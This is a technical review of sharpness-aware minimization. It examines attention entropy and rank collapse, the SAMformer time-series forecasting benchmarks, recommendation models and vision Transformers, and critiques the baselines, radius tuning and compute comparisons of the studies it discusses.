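The proof assumes that W_Q W_Kᵀ is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, which holds if the query and key weights are identical. The logit matrix then has the same properties, so its singular values equal its eigenvalues and their sum is its trace. This trace equals the trace of XᵀX W_Q W_Kᵀ, which is at most the largest eigenvalue of W_Q W_Kᵀ times the trace of XᵀX, and that gives the bound.

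Ordinary Transformers, including the one in this experiment, train queries and keys separately, so they don't meet the assumption. The bound still holds, because the nuclear norm of a product of two matrices is at most the product of their Frobenius norms. Applying this to X and W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ gives the same inequality for any query and key weights.

A more serious gap is that the proposition bounds the logits but does not directly bound the attention matrix, which the softmax produces from them. Ilbert and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that a small nuclear norm does not always mean a low rank. For example, if the logits for seven channels are c on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, the nuclear norm of the logit matrix is 7c, which shrinks with c, but its rank is 7 for any positive c.

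| Diagonal logit c | Rank of the logits | Nuclear norm of the logits | Share of attention on the channel itself | Nuclear norm of the attention matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.07 | 14.4% | 1.01 |
| 10 | 7 | 70 | 99.97% | 7.00 |

When the logits are tiny, attention is almost uniform and the attention matrix is nearly rank 1, with a nuclear norm close to 1, even though the logits still have full rank. The conclusion of the rank argument is therefore right in this extreme case, but the bound does not explain why. At maximum entropy, every row is uniform, so all rows are identical and the rank is exactly 1.

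Below the maximum, entropy and rank can both be high. If each channel gives half its attention to itself and splits the rest evenly, the entropy is 1.59, or 82% of the maximum, and the attention matrix still has rank 7 and a nuclear norm of 3.5. Raising entropy can therefore leave channels distinct, but whether σReparam keeps them distinct depends on the attention matrix that training produces.

The argument also holds only if σReparam makes the weights small. Ilbert and colleagues' poster describes the norm of W_Q W_Kᵀ as going to zero under σReparam, but nothing in the method pushes it towards zero. γ can grow or shrink to reduce the loss, and Zhai and colleagues point out that σReparam leaves the network as expressive as before. Low rank is therefore a plausible explanation of what happened in these runs, but the proposition does not show that σReparam must cause it.

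### Attention matrices on real data

Ilbert and colleagues' experiments on real forecasting data support the rank explanation. They trained models on Weather, a dataset of 21 meteorological indicators recorded every ten minutes in 2020, and plotted the attention matrices after training. Their model, SAMformer, is trained with SAM and includes a normalisation step that reduces the effect of shifts between training and test data. The plain Transformer in these comparisons has the same architecture and normalisation but is trained without SAM.

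The plain Transformer's attention matrix had low values on the diagonal, so each indicator paid little attention to its own history. SAMformer's had a strong diagonal. With σReparam, the rows were almost identical, which is rank collapse. When Ilbert and colleagues combined SAM with σReparam, some of the diagonal remained but most other structure disappeared. The nuclear norms were consistent with the plots. σReparam lowered them well below those of the plain Transformer, and SAM raised them slightly above.

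The plain Transformer also failed differently on different datasets. Its attention matrix became nearly the identity on the artificial data, but put little weight on the diagonal on Weather. SAM barely changed the attention pattern on the artificial data and strengthened the diagonal on Weather. Ilbert and colleagues do not report entropy for Weather, but moving weight from the twenty other indicators onto one diagonal entry usually concentrates a row, so SAM may well have lowered entropy there.

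SAMformer's results depend on more than a strong diagonal. Ilbert and colleagues fixed the attention matrix at the identity and trained the rest of the model with SAM. Across eight datasets, the full SAMformer's squared error was 11.9% lower overall than this version's, so the small weights off the diagonal carry useful information about how the channels relate. In the artificial data the channels were independent, so those weights carried no such information.

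They also ran σReparam on ETTh1, hourly readings from an electricity transformer, and Exchange, daily exchange rates for eight countries. On its own, σReparam did not match SAMformer and sometimes did worse than the plain Transformer. Adding it to SAM did not improve on SAM alone and greatly increased training time. Training with SAM left λ_max at about a tenth of the plain Transformer's on both datasets, a much smaller reduction than on the artificial problem.

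Both sets of experiments used one small, single-layer architecture, and the artificial problem suits a linear model. The experiments are strong evidence that SAM can work without restoring entropy, but weaker evidence about deep networks, where Zhai and colleagues found that collapse accompanied divergence and that σReparam helped.

### When is collapse benign?

Qi and colleagues' distinction between benign and malignant collapse helps reconcile the two sets of results. The near-identity attention on the artificial data is the benign kind, whereas the crashes in their deep networks usually came with attention that was also low-rank.

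Qi and colleagues trace the difference to the singular values of the product of the query and key weights. Their index divides the sum of the s largest squared singular values by the sum of all the squared singular values. For a head with 64-dimensional queries and keys, an index above 99% at s = 4 means that four of 64 directions account for almost the entire product. The sum was spread over many directions in a network that trained successfully, but concentrated in fewer than ten in one that crashed.

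Qi and colleagues prove that if the inputs have low rank and a few large singular values dominate the query–key product, the attention matrix is very likely to be concentrated and low-rank. They also describe a feedback loop in which low-rank inputs give low-rank updates to the query and key weights, these updates make attention collapse onto a few tokens, and the collapsed attention passes a lower-rank input to the next layer. Their theorem covers one layer at a time, but they observed this sequence in image classifiers and a GPT model.

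This fits the artificial forecasting problem, whose inputs are independent random numbers with no low-rank structure. The network also has only one layer, so a collapsed attention matrix cannot corrupt the inputs of a later layer. Whether identity attention is "benign" therefore depends on both the network and the task. It does no harm when each channel can be forecast from its own past. But if every head in a language model attended from each token only to itself, the model could not use the surrounding text.

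Two studies of other small models, neither of which used SAM, also show no consistent relation between entropy and performance. *Mitigating Attention Localization in Small Scale* (2025) describes a method that redistributes attention in small versions of BERT, a language model for classifying and interpreting text. The method raised attention entropy where collapse was most pronounced, and one variant, BP-High, brought moderate improvements on most tasks of the GLUE language-understanding benchmark. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* reports that a modified attention layer improved small image classifiers while entropy in the affected layers stayed as low as before. The first result suggests that raising entropy can help in some networks, and the second suggests that a network with low entropy can improve for other reasons.

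### Larger models

No published experiment appears to have measured attention entropy with and without SAM in a larger Transformer. The closest evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who trained vision Transformers with SAM and found that the models' attention maps looked easier to interpret, with attention more visibly on the relevant parts of the image. They judged this from pictures and gave no entropy figures. Sharper outlines in the maps could accompany either a rise or a fall in entropy.

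SAM also improves models without attention, which is indirect evidence against the entropy account. In Chen and colleagues' tests, it raised the ImageNet accuracy of Mixer-B/16 by 11.0 percentage points, about twice the gain for the comparable vision Transformer. It also lowered the forecasting errors of TSMixer, a network built entirely from multi-layer perceptrons, in Ilbert and colleagues' tests. SAM cannot be helping these models by restoring attention entropy, but it could still have an additional effect through attention in Transformers, which only a direct measurement would reveal.

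*Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) analyses a simplified model with several attention heads that learns a set of features one after another. It treats the time taken to learn each feature as a share of the total and computes the entropy of these shares, which is high when the times are similar. It proves that this entropy is higher under SAM than under gradient descent early in training, so SAM learns the features more evenly. The result concerns the order and pace of learning, and implies nothing about attention entropy, which measures how widely a head spreads its attention.

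A direct test in a large model would have to specify which entropy it measures. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) measures entropy in two ways for an image model whose heads learned to attend to different regions. The average of the heads' entropies was lower than in DINOv2, a widely used vision Transformer. The entropy of the heads' averaged attention was high, because the heads together covered much of the image. If seven heads each attended only to a different one of seven tokens, the per-head entropy would be zero and the entropy of the averaged attention would be 1.95, the maximum. A study of SAM could therefore find entropy collapse in a network using one measure and not find it using the other.

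## Does SAM improve forecasting and recommendation models?

On real forecasting data, SAM clearly improved the small Transformer that Ilbert and colleagues had tested on artificial data. It is less clear whether the resulting model, SAMformer, beats good forecasters trained without SAM.

### The SAMformer benchmark

Ilbert and colleagues used eight public datasets: Weather, Exchange, four sets of electricity transformer readings (ETTh1, ETTh2, ETTm1 and ETTm2), Electricity (the consumption of 321 clients) and Traffic (readings from 862 road sensors). Each model receives the last 512 time steps of every variable (the look-back window) and forecasts the next 96, 192, 336 or 720 steps (the horizon). The score is the mean squared error on test data, averaged over five runs with different random seeds.

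Such data often drift. For example, a client's electricity use might double between the training and test periods. Reversible instance normalisation (RevIN) reduces this problem. For each variable in each window, it subtracts the window's mean, divides by the window's standard deviation and applies a trained scale and shift. It then reverses these steps on the network's forecast. Ignoring the trained scale and shift, a value of 120 in a window with mean 100 and standard deviation 10 becomes 2, and so does a value of 240 in a window with mean 200 and standard deviation 20. If the network then forecasts 1.5, RevIN turns this into 115 for the first window and 230 for the second.

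SAMformer and the plain Transformer differ only in the use of SAM, so comparing them isolates its effect. Ilbert and colleagues also trained TSMixer, the attention-free network, with and without SAM. The table shows their results, averaged over the four horizons.

| Dataset | Transformer | SAMformer | Change | TSMixer | TSMixer with SAM | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.554 | 0.410 | −26% | 0.439 | 0.420 | −4% |
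| ETTh2 | 0.412 | 0.344 | −16% | 0.357 | 0.354 | −1% |
| ETTm1 | 0.427 | 0.373 | −13% | 0.385 | 0.378 | −2% |
| ETTm2 | 0.302 | 0.269 | −11% | 0.289 | 0.283 | −2% |
| Electricity | 0.209 | 0.181 | −13% | 0.209 | 0.198 | −6% |
| Exchange | 0.620 | 0.445 | −28% | 0.593 | 0.532 | −10% |
| Traffic | 0.458 | 0.425 | −7% | 0.620 | 0.439 | −29% |
| Weather | 0.279 | 0.260 | −6% | 0.267 | 0.255 | −4% |

SAMformer had a lower error than the plain Transformer in all 32 combinations of dataset and horizon. On ETTh1 at horizon 96, for example, its error was 0.381, compared with 0.509 for the Transformer. Summed over all combinations, SAMformer's error was 16.96% lower, but datasets with large errors, such as Exchange, count for more in this figure. Without Exchange, the reduction is 14.3%.

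SAM also made the results more consistent across seeds. The standard deviation never exceeded 0.018 for SAMformer but reached 0.192 for the plain Transformer. A single training run with SAM is therefore less likely to produce a bad model.

Other models beat SAMformer on two of the datasets. On Exchange, two forecasting Transformers, iTransformer and PatchTST (which forecasts each variable separately), had lower errors at every horizon. At horizon 96, iTransformer's error was 0.086 and SAMformer's was 0.161. On Weather, TSMixer with SAM had lower errors than SAMformer at every horizon (0.189 against 0.197 at horizon 96), as did iTransformer and PatchTST at the two shortest.

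### TSMixer improves without attention

SAM cut TSMixer's total error by 9.58%, even though the network has no attention that could collapse.

Traffic accounts for 60% of that gain and Exchange for another 20%. On the other six datasets together, SAM lowered the error by only 3.1%. Without SAM, TSMixer's results on Traffic varied widely between runs. At horizon 192, its error averaged 0.637 with a standard deviation of 0.444, compared with 0.433 and 0.009 with SAM. SAM seems mainly to have prevented a few very bad runs on Traffic.

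Ilbert and colleagues suggest that TSMixer responds less to SAM because it is nearly linear. In a linear model with squared error, the Hessian depends only on the inputs, so the curvature is the same for all weights and there is no flatter region for SAM to find. This could explain TSMixer's small gains on most datasets, although it contains nonlinear layers.

### How did they choose the radius?

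SAMformer's perturbation radius ρ ranged from 0.1 on Traffic at horizon 192 to 1.0 on Electricity at horizon 720, compared with Foret and colleagues' default of 0.05 for image classifiers. Ilbert and colleagues say each value performed best for its dataset and horizon, and the only sweep of radii they plot shows test error. This suggests that they chose ρ on the test data, which would make SAM look better than it is.

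The same concern applies to TSMixer's SAM radii. In three of its 32 combinations the listed radius is 0, which means ordinary training. If 0 is one of the options and the radius is chosen by lowest test error, TSMixer with SAM can never score worse than TSMixer without it.

The possible bias from choosing the best radius is small. Suppose SAM had no effect, results varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.003, and the researchers averaged five runs at each of ten radii. The best average would be about 0.002 too low by chance. The gap between SAMformer and the plain Transformer is usually many times larger, reaching 0.128 on ETTh1 at horizon 96. But chance could account for much of TSMixer's gain of 0.003 on ETTh2.

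SAMformer also did not need a precisely tuned radius ρ. Its test error fell fairly smoothly as ρ grew, and it generally beat TSMixer when ρ was above about 0.7. Using one large radius for every dataset would probably have kept most of the improvement.

### Did the other models see less history?

Ilbert and colleagues copied their iTransformer and PatchTST results from the paper that introduced iTransformer instead of running the models themselves. Those models were almost certainly given only 96 past steps instead of 512. *Leveraging 2D Information for Long-term Time Series Forecasting with Vanilla Transformers* (2024) lists the same figures at a look-back of 96, including 0.174 on Weather and 0.395 on Traffic. *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words* (2022), which introduced PatchTST, gives 96 steps as the default for earlier Transformers and notes that this can make them look worse than they are.

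The difference in look-back length matters most for data with long cycles. Ninety-six hourly readings cover four days, while 512 cover about three weeks. *TSMixer* (2023) proves that, for a series made up of a repeating pattern and a smooth trend, some linear model has bounded forecast error if the look-back is longer than one full cycle. A weekly cycle in hourly data takes 168 steps, so a 96-step window is too short to meet this condition.

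*FAiT* (2026) tested several look-back lengths on ETTh1 and found that iTransformer and PatchTST improved up to a moderate length, then became noticeably worse at 512 steps. The short window could therefore have made the copied results on that dataset look better.

Three older Transformers in the benchmark, FEDformer, Autoformer and Informer, did not have this handicap on most datasets. Their figures come originally from *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words*, which ran each model at six look-back lengths and kept the best result. On Exchange, Ilbert and colleagues instead used figures from the models' original papers, which ran them without RevIN.

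A fairer test compares SAMformer with models trained without SAM on 512-step inputs. *TSMixer* reports such results for its own model, which also uses RevIN, and lists better results for PatchTST than those Ilbert and colleagues used. The table gives the errors at horizon 96.

| Dataset | SAMformer | TSMixer, rerun by Ilbert and colleagues | TSMixer, original paper | PatchTST, copied by Ilbert and colleagues | PatchTST, listed in *TSMixer* |
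|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.381 | 0.398 | 0.361 | 0.414 | 0.370 |
| ETTh2 | 0.295 | 0.308 | 0.274 | 0.302 | 0.274 |
| Weather | 0.197 | 0.214 | 0.145 | 0.177 | 0.149 |
| Electricity | 0.155 | 0.173 | 0.131 | – | 0.129 |

At horizon 96, SAMformer has higher error than the original TSMixer and the stronger PatchTST results on all four datasets. *Linear Transformers as VAR Models* (2025) also reports lower errors than SAMformer's on Weather at this horizon, 0.149 for PatchTST and 0.158 for iTransformer. SAMformer does better at longer horizons on some datasets. Averaged over the four horizons, its error is slightly lower than the original TSMixer's on ETTh1 (0.410 against 0.412) and ETTh2 (0.344 against 0.355), but higher on Traffic (0.425 against 0.408).

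Ilbert and colleagues say that their TSMixer results differ from the original ones because the original ones came from a single seed. This cannot explain the gap on Weather, where their five runs had an average error of 0.214 with a standard deviation of 0.004, and the original error was 0.145. Different settings or data preparation are more likely causes. On Traffic, the original TSMixer had a lower error without SAM (0.408) than the rerun had with it (0.439), so good settings might have prevented the bad runs that SAM fixed.

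This weakens Ilbert and colleagues' claim that SAMformer beats TSMixer by 14.33%, but it doesn't undermine their comparison between SAMformer and the plain Transformer, because they ran both under the same conditions.

### SAMformer in later comparisons

Independent tests of SAMformer appear to be scarce. *CAMP* (2026) compares a new forecaster with eight other models on seven of the same datasets, but SAMformer is not one of the eight. For each model, dataset and horizon, it reports the best result from look-backs of 96, 336 and 512 steps. This removes the handicap of a short window but favours models whose results vary a lot between settings.

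A high rank on these datasets may not mean much in practice. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026), in *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, argue that the field now competes for small gains on a fixed set of datasets, horizons and error measures, and that this can displace the goal of useful forecasting. The datasets may also be poor tests of attention between variables. In the *TSMixer* paper, a version of the model that never combined information across variables did about as well as the full model.

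Some newer forecasting models use SAM as one of several components. *TimeCF* (2025) adds it to a model based on the earlier forecaster TimeMixer, and *SETTer* (2026) uses it to counter unstable training in a Transformer with sparse attention. This adoption shows that other researchers find SAM useful, but it is not an independent measurement of how much SAM contributes.

SAMformer has also held up reasonably well against much larger pretrained models. Ilbert and colleagues compared it with MOIRAI, a forecasting Transformer pretrained on nearly 27 billion samples. Over six datasets, SAMformer's total error was 6.9%, 1.1% and 7.6% lower than that of the small, base and large versions of MOIRAI. SAMformer has fewer than half a million parameters, while the MOIRAI versions have between 14 million and 314 million. But SAMformer trained on each dataset before forecasting it, and MOIRAI did not.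 All three versions of MOIRAI had lower errors than SAMformer on the Weather dataset.

*How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?* (2025) independently finds that a SAMformer with 49,500 parameters, trained from scratch, can do better than large pretrained models when data are limited and differ from the models' pretraining data.

### Smoothing the loss of pretrained models

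Zhang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Lost in the Non-convex Loss Landscape*, found that fine-tuning Timer, a pretrained Transformer forecaster, on all of a dataset's training data often gave a higher test error than training the same network from scratch. On the Weather dataset, for example, the error was 0.161 with fine-tuning and 0.153 from scratch. Fine-tuning reached the lowest training loss, so the model was overfitting, which they attribute to a sharp, uneven loss surface left by pretraining.

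Their method, Smoothed Full Fine-tuning (SFF), changes the weights once, before fine-tuning starts:

1. Create a second copy of the network with random starting weights.
2. Replace each pretrained weight with α times its value plus (1 − α) times the random weight, where α is 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9.
3. Fine-tune the resulting network as usual.

Unlike SAM, this adds no gradient computations. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on Timer at horizon 96, averaging four seeds.

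| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with SAM | SFF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange | 0.090 | 0.088 | 0.081 |
| ETTh1 | 0.367 | 0.362 | 0.355 |
| ETTh2 | 0.304 | 0.296 | 0.274 |
| ETTm1 | 0.312 | 0.309 | 0.297 |
| ETTm2 | 0.176 | 0.175 | 0.161 |
| Weather | 0.158 | 0.157 | 0.145 |

SAM lowered the error by an average of 1.4%, and SFF by 7.5%. SAM helped much less than in SAMformer, possibly because fine-tuning starts from weights that already forecast well. A different radius might also have worked better. The results for all the methods are probably a little optimistic, because Zhang and colleagues report the best score across the ten training epochs.

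SFF also lowered errors on most datasets for the seven other pretrained models tested, but this is weak evidence that flatness helps. According to the theory behind SFF, the Hessian of the mixed network is about α times that of the pretrained network plus (1 − α) times that of the random one. The derivation treats the loss as quadratic between the two sets of weights. A quadratic loss has the same Hessian everywhere, so under that assumption mixing would not change the curvature.

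The benefit may have a simpler explanation. Random starting weights average about zero, so mixing them in shrinks the pretrained weights and adds some noise, which could reduce overfitting regardless of its effect on sharpness. Mixing also lowered Timer's error by 6.13% on average before any fine-tuning, so part of the benefit does not depend on making the network easier to train. The scale of the noise matters, since random weights of variance 1, much larger than standard starting weights, raised the error on Exchange from 0.09 to 5.99.

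### Recommendation models

A sequential recommender uses a person's past choices to predict the next item they will choose. Most users have a short history, so a Transformer can easily overfit. Lai, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Transformers without Self-supervised Learning*, applied SAM to SASRec, a standard Transformer recommender, and called the result SAMRec. They tested it on Amazon purchases of beauty products, sports goods and toys, and on Yelp reviews, running each experiment ten times.

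The study compares SAMRec with two recommenders that add self-supervised training, which creates extra learning tasks from the data. S³Rec learns to fill in hidden items and attributes, and CL4SRec learns to match altered versions of the same user's history. One of the study's measures is the hit rate, the share of users whose actual next item is among the model's top ten suggestions.

| Model | Beauty | Sports | Toys | Yelp |
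|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | 5.63% | 3.26% | 6.92% | 3.33% |
| S³Rec | 5.74% | 3.35% | 7.13% | 3.40% |
| CL4SRec | 6.30% | 3.51% | 7.65% | 3.76% |
| SAMRec | 6.38% | 3.62% | 7.72% | 3.81% |

SAM raised SASRec's hit rate by 11% to 14%. On the Beauty dataset, the number of correct suggestions per 1,000 users rose from about 56 to 64. SAMRec's lead over CL4SRec was only 1% to 3%, and CL4SRec was slightly ahead on Beauty by a measure that also counts how high the right item is ranked.

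Lai and colleagues also plotted the loss around each trained model and found that SASRec's largest curvature, a measure of sharpness, was almost ten times that of S³Rec and CL4SRec. Adding SAM to those two flatter models raised their hit rates by 2.4% to 6.0%, less than it did for SASRec. The smaller gains are to be expected if SAM helps by removing sharpness, but they would also appear if self-supervised training had already fixed much of the overfitting, leaving less for any other method to improve.

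The comparison is slightly biased towards SAMRec, because Lai and colleagues tried five radii for it, from 0.001 to 10, but left the other models at their default settings. Performance was stable for radii between 0.1 and 1, so the gain over SASRec does not seem to depend on the exact radius chosen.

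## Does SAM improve vision Transformers?

ViT-B/16 is a base-sized vision Transformer (ViT) that treats each 16 × 16 pixel patch as a token, so a 224 × 224 image gives 196 tokens. Chen and colleagues trained it on ImageNet for 300 epochs with AdamW, altering the images only by random cropping and mirroring. They then trained it again with SAM, leaving every other setting unchanged. They made the same comparison with the attention-free Mixer-B/16 and with ResNet-152.

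| | ResNet-152 | with SAM | ViT-B/16 | with SAM | Mixer-B/16 | with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78.5% | 79.3% | 74.6% | 79.9% | 66.4% | 77.4% |
| Accuracy on corrupted images | 50.0% | 52.2% | 46.6% | 56.5% | 33.8% | 48.8% |
| Training loss | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| Training loss after adding noise to the weights | 2.39 | 2.16 | 6.66 | 0.96 | 7.78 | 1.01 |
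| λ_max | 179.8 | 42.0 | 738.8 | 20.9 | 1644.4 | 22.5 |

SAM raised the ViT's accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, the Mixer's by 11.0 and the ResNet's by only 0.8, which put the ViT ahead of the ResNet. On ImageNet-C, a set of test photographs degraded by noise, blur or bad weather, the ViT gained 9.9 points. Training loss rose in all three networks, so SAM improved generalisation while fitting the training images less closely. It also cut the ViT's λ_max to about a thirty-fifth of its value without SAM, and λ_max fell in every group of weights that Chen and colleagues measured.

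They attribute the uneven gains to the assumptions about images built into each architecture. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter everywhere, which suits photographs, whereas a ViT has to learn from data how patches relate. A hybrid that feeds the output of a ResNet-50 into a ViT-B/16 gained only 2.7 points from SAM. Gains were larger for longer inputs. For the small ViT, SAM added 2.1 points with 49 patches, 3.7 with 196 and 5.3 with 784.

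The comparison was fair to ordinary training in most respects. Chen and colleagues tuned the learning rate, weight decay and dropout before they added SAM. They reported the best of several perturbation radii, which favours SAM a little, but even a radius of 0.05 gave 77.5%, against 79.9% at the best value of 0.2. The gain does not depend on AdamW, since SAM also raised accuracy from 71.5% to 79.1% with momentum SGD, which usually trains Transformers poorly.

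*Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* (Zhong, Milsom and Murray, 2026) reproduces the result with the smaller ViT-S/16, trained three times with each method. SAM raised the model's accuracy on new images from 74.26% to 79.17% with AdamW, and from 74.95% to 79.97% with the Muon optimiser. With AdamW, SAM lowered its accuracy on the training images by 1.4 points. SAM improved the accuracy of a ResNet-50 by only 0.64 points.

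### How does the gain depend on the amount of data?

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on random subsets of ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images.

| Share of ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/16 with SAM | Gain for ViT-B/16 | Gain for ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 74.6% | 79.9% | 5.3 | 0.8 |
| Half | 64.9% | 75.4% | 10.5 | 1.4 |
| A quarter | 52.4% | 66.8% | 14.4 | 2.3 |
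| A tenth | 32.8% | 46.1% | 13.3 | 2.5 |

The ViT trained with SAM on half the images was slightly more accurate than the ViT trained without it on all of them, so in this setting SAM improved accuracy more than doubling the data did. But SAM did not remove the ViT's need for data. With a tenth of ImageNet, the ResNet reached 54.6% accuracy without SAM, well above the ViT's 46.1% with it.

The benefit shrinks with more data. Chen and colleagues pretrained the networks with SAM on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection with about 21,000 classes, and then fine-tuned them on ordinary ImageNet without SAM. The gain was 1.4 points for the ViT, 2.3 for the Mixer and 0.3 for the ResNet. This would be expected if SAM mainly limits overfitting, since a network trained on more images overfits less.

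### SAM against data augmentation

Data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, is the usual way to limit overfitting in ViTs. Chen and colleagues compared SAM with strong augmentation that combines Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, and RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen changes such as rotations and colour shifts.

On all of ImageNet, augmentation alone raised the ViT's accuracy by 5.0 points to 79.6%, SAM alone raised it by 5.3 points to 79.9%, and the two together raised it by 6.9 points to 81.5%, so much of their benefit overlaps. With augmentation, SAM added 1.9 points and worked best with a radius of 0.05 instead of 0.2. When trained on a tenth of the images, the ViT reached 46.1% with SAM and 38.5% with augmentation, and adding augmentation to SAM did not help (45.7%).

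The two methods had very different effects on sharpness.

| ViT-B/16 | Accuracy | λ_max | Training loss | Training loss after adding noise to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.6% | 738.8 | 0.65 | 6.66 |
| SAM | 79.9% | 20.9 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Augmentation | 79.6% | 1659.3 | 0.85 | 1.23 |

The model trained with SAM and the model trained with augmentation were almost equally accurate, but λ_max was 79 times higher with augmentation. Augmentation more than doubled λ_max and still improved accuracy by 5.0 points. A model can therefore generalise well without a low λ_max, and the fall in λ_max under SAM does not by itself show why SAM helps.

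Average-case sharpness is more consistent with the view that flatter minima generalise better. Random noise in the weights raised the training loss by 6.01 after ordinary training, by 0.38 after augmentation and by 0.14 after SAM. Augmentation and SAM both made the loss flatter in typical directions, but only SAM flattened the steepest one. The simpler claim that any sharp minimum generalises badly still does not hold.

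Chen and colleagues also retuned the augmented run, cutting its peak learning rate from 0.003 to 0.001 and its weight decay from 0.3 to 0.1. A lower learning rate raises the stability threshold, so augmentation may not be the only reason for the high λ_max. Even so, λ_max did not predict accuracy here, because the sharper model was still more accurate.

A second experiment weakens the link between the average-case measure and accuracy too. Without SAM, raising the weight decay from 0.2 to 0.5 increased λ_max from 507 to 2,252 and the rise in loss under noise from 3.71 to 6.23, while accuracy stayed between 74.2% and 74.7%. Stronger weight decay also shrinks the weights, so noise of a fixed size disturbs them more. Adaptive sharpness is meant to correct for this.

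SAM, by contrast, increased the L2 norm of the ViT's weights from 269 to 354. If scaling up all the weights equally left the network's outputs unchanged, curvature would fall with the square of the scaling factor, so here it would fall 1.7-fold. Larger weights alone would then explain little of the thirty-five-fold fall in λ_max.

Flatter solutions don't always improve accuracy. In a small medical-imaging test, *Do Sharpness-based Optimizers Improve Generalization in Medical Image Analysis?* (2024) reports that SAM raised a ViT's accuracy from 80% to 82.5% and cut λ_max from 19.4 to 0.65. Two SAM variants, GSAM and CR-SAM, also found flatter solutions than Adam but did not improve accuracy.

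### SAM against current training recipes

Most experiments that show a large gain from SAM leave out strong augmentation on purpose. Zhong and colleagues, for example, omitted Mixup and RandAugment to isolate the effect of the optimiser. This is sensible for studying SAM, but it makes the baseline weaker than what engineers would use in practice.

Beyer, Zhai and Kolesnikov (2022), in *Better plain ViT baselines for ImageNet-1k*, showed how much the baseline matters. They trained ViT-S/16 without SAM, with light RandAugment and Mixup, and made a few small changes, such as using a smaller batch size and averaging the patch vectors before classification. The table compares their result with three SAM experiments. All runs lasted 300 epochs.

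| ViT-S/16 | No SAM, no strong augmentation | SAM only | Light augmentation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 74.4% | 78.1% | – |
| Becker and colleagues | 73.0% | 78.2% | – |
| Zhong and colleagues | 74.3% | 79.2% | – |
| Beyer and colleagues | 73.7% | – | 80.0% |

The second row comes from *Momentum-SAM* (Becker, Altrock and Risse, 2024). The four baselines are within 1.4 points of one another, so the comparison is reasonable even though the setups differ. Light augmentation improved results at least as much as SAM did, without computing a second gradient.

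For the larger ViT-B/16, Chen and colleagues reached 81.5% accuracy with SAM and augmentation together, while the standard DeiT-B recipe, which does not use SAM, reaches 81.8%. Newer recipes have continued to develop augmentation. *DeiT III* (2022) converts each image to greyscale, inverts some of its tones or blurs it, choosing one of the three at random, and reaches 83.1% with a ViT-B trained on ImageNet alone. SAM might improve these recipes too, but the gain would probably be closer to the 1.9 points it added to Chen and colleagues' augmented ViT than to the 5.3 points it added without augmentation.

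Zhong and colleagues improved SAM itself when it was combined with Muon. Ordinary SAM limits the total length of the uphill move. Their spectral version limits the spectral norm of the move in each weight matrix, which spreads the move evenly over the matrix's directions instead of following the few strongest ones. With Muon, the spectral version reached 80.23%, against 79.97% for ordinary SAM. With AdamW, it did worse than ordinary SAM (78.71% against 79.17%). The better version therefore depends on the optimiser that uses the resulting gradient.

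### Comparisons at equal compute

Because SAM doubles the computation per update, a fair test gives ordinary training the same total computation. Chen and colleagues trained their ViTs without SAM for 600 epochs instead of 300 and found no improvement. Becker and colleagues' results allow a similar comparison, although each result is from a single run.

| | AdamW, 90 epochs | AdamW, 300 epochs | SAM, 90 epochs | SAM, 300 epochs |
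|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation, in epochs of ordinary training | 90 | 300 | 180 | 600 |
| ViT-S/32 | 67.0% | 67.2% | 69.1% | 71.4% |
| ViT-S/16 | 72.6% | 73.0% | 75.8% | 78.2% |

For ViT-S/16, 90 epochs with SAM beat 300 epochs without it by 2.8 points, using 40% less computation. Extra epochs help little here because the network has already fitted the training images. Beyer and colleagues saw the same plateau without Mixup and RandAugment, at 73.6% after 90 epochs and 73.7% after 300. With both augmentations, accuracy rose from 76.5% after 90 epochs to 78.5% after 150 and 80.0% after 300. SAM thus makes better use of extra computation than longer training on nearly unaltered images, but longer training on augmented images is better still.

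Several methods try to keep SAM's gain with less computation. *Towards Efficient and Scalable Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2022) introduced LookSAM, which computes the second gradient only once every few updates. In between, it reuses the part of SAM's gradient that is perpendicular to the ordinary gradient. With one full SAM step in five, ViT-B/16 reached 79.8%, the same as with SAM at every step, and the measured training time fell from 103.1 to 68.6 seconds. Using SAM on every fifth update without this reuse gave 75.7%, barely above the 74.7% of ordinary training. Becker and colleagues found a smaller benefit on ViT-S/32, where LookSAM scored 68.0%, halfway between AdamW and SAM.

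Becker and colleagues' own method, Momentum-SAM, needs only one gradient per step. It shifts the weights against the optimiser's accumulated momentum, which is the direction of the last update. That update has usually overshot the lowest point along this direction, so shifting further raises the loss, as SAM's uphill move does. After 300 epochs, ViT-S/16 trained with Momentum-SAM scored 75.8%, a gain over AdamW about half as large as SAM's. With the same computing budget as SAM, Momentum-SAM did better on ViT-S/32 (70.1% against 69.1%).

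Tests of SAM variants that need less computation can understate what ordinary SAM achieves. Ratchatorn and Tanaka found that SAM improved ViT-B/16 by only 2.0 points, but they fixed its radius at the default of 0.05. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, that radius gave little more than half the gain from a radius of 0.2. Ratchatorn and Tanaka's baseline was also 5.4 points below Chen and colleagues', so the variants' small leads over SAM may not hold with better tuning.

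### Fine-tuning and large vision models

Most engineers fine-tune a pretrained ViT on their own task, and SAM can be used in either pretraining or fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues pretrained ViTs on ImageNet with SAM, then fine-tuned them without it on four smaller datasets. Average accuracy rose from 91.5% to 93.2% for ViT-B/16 and from 90.0% to 92.6% for ViT-S/16.

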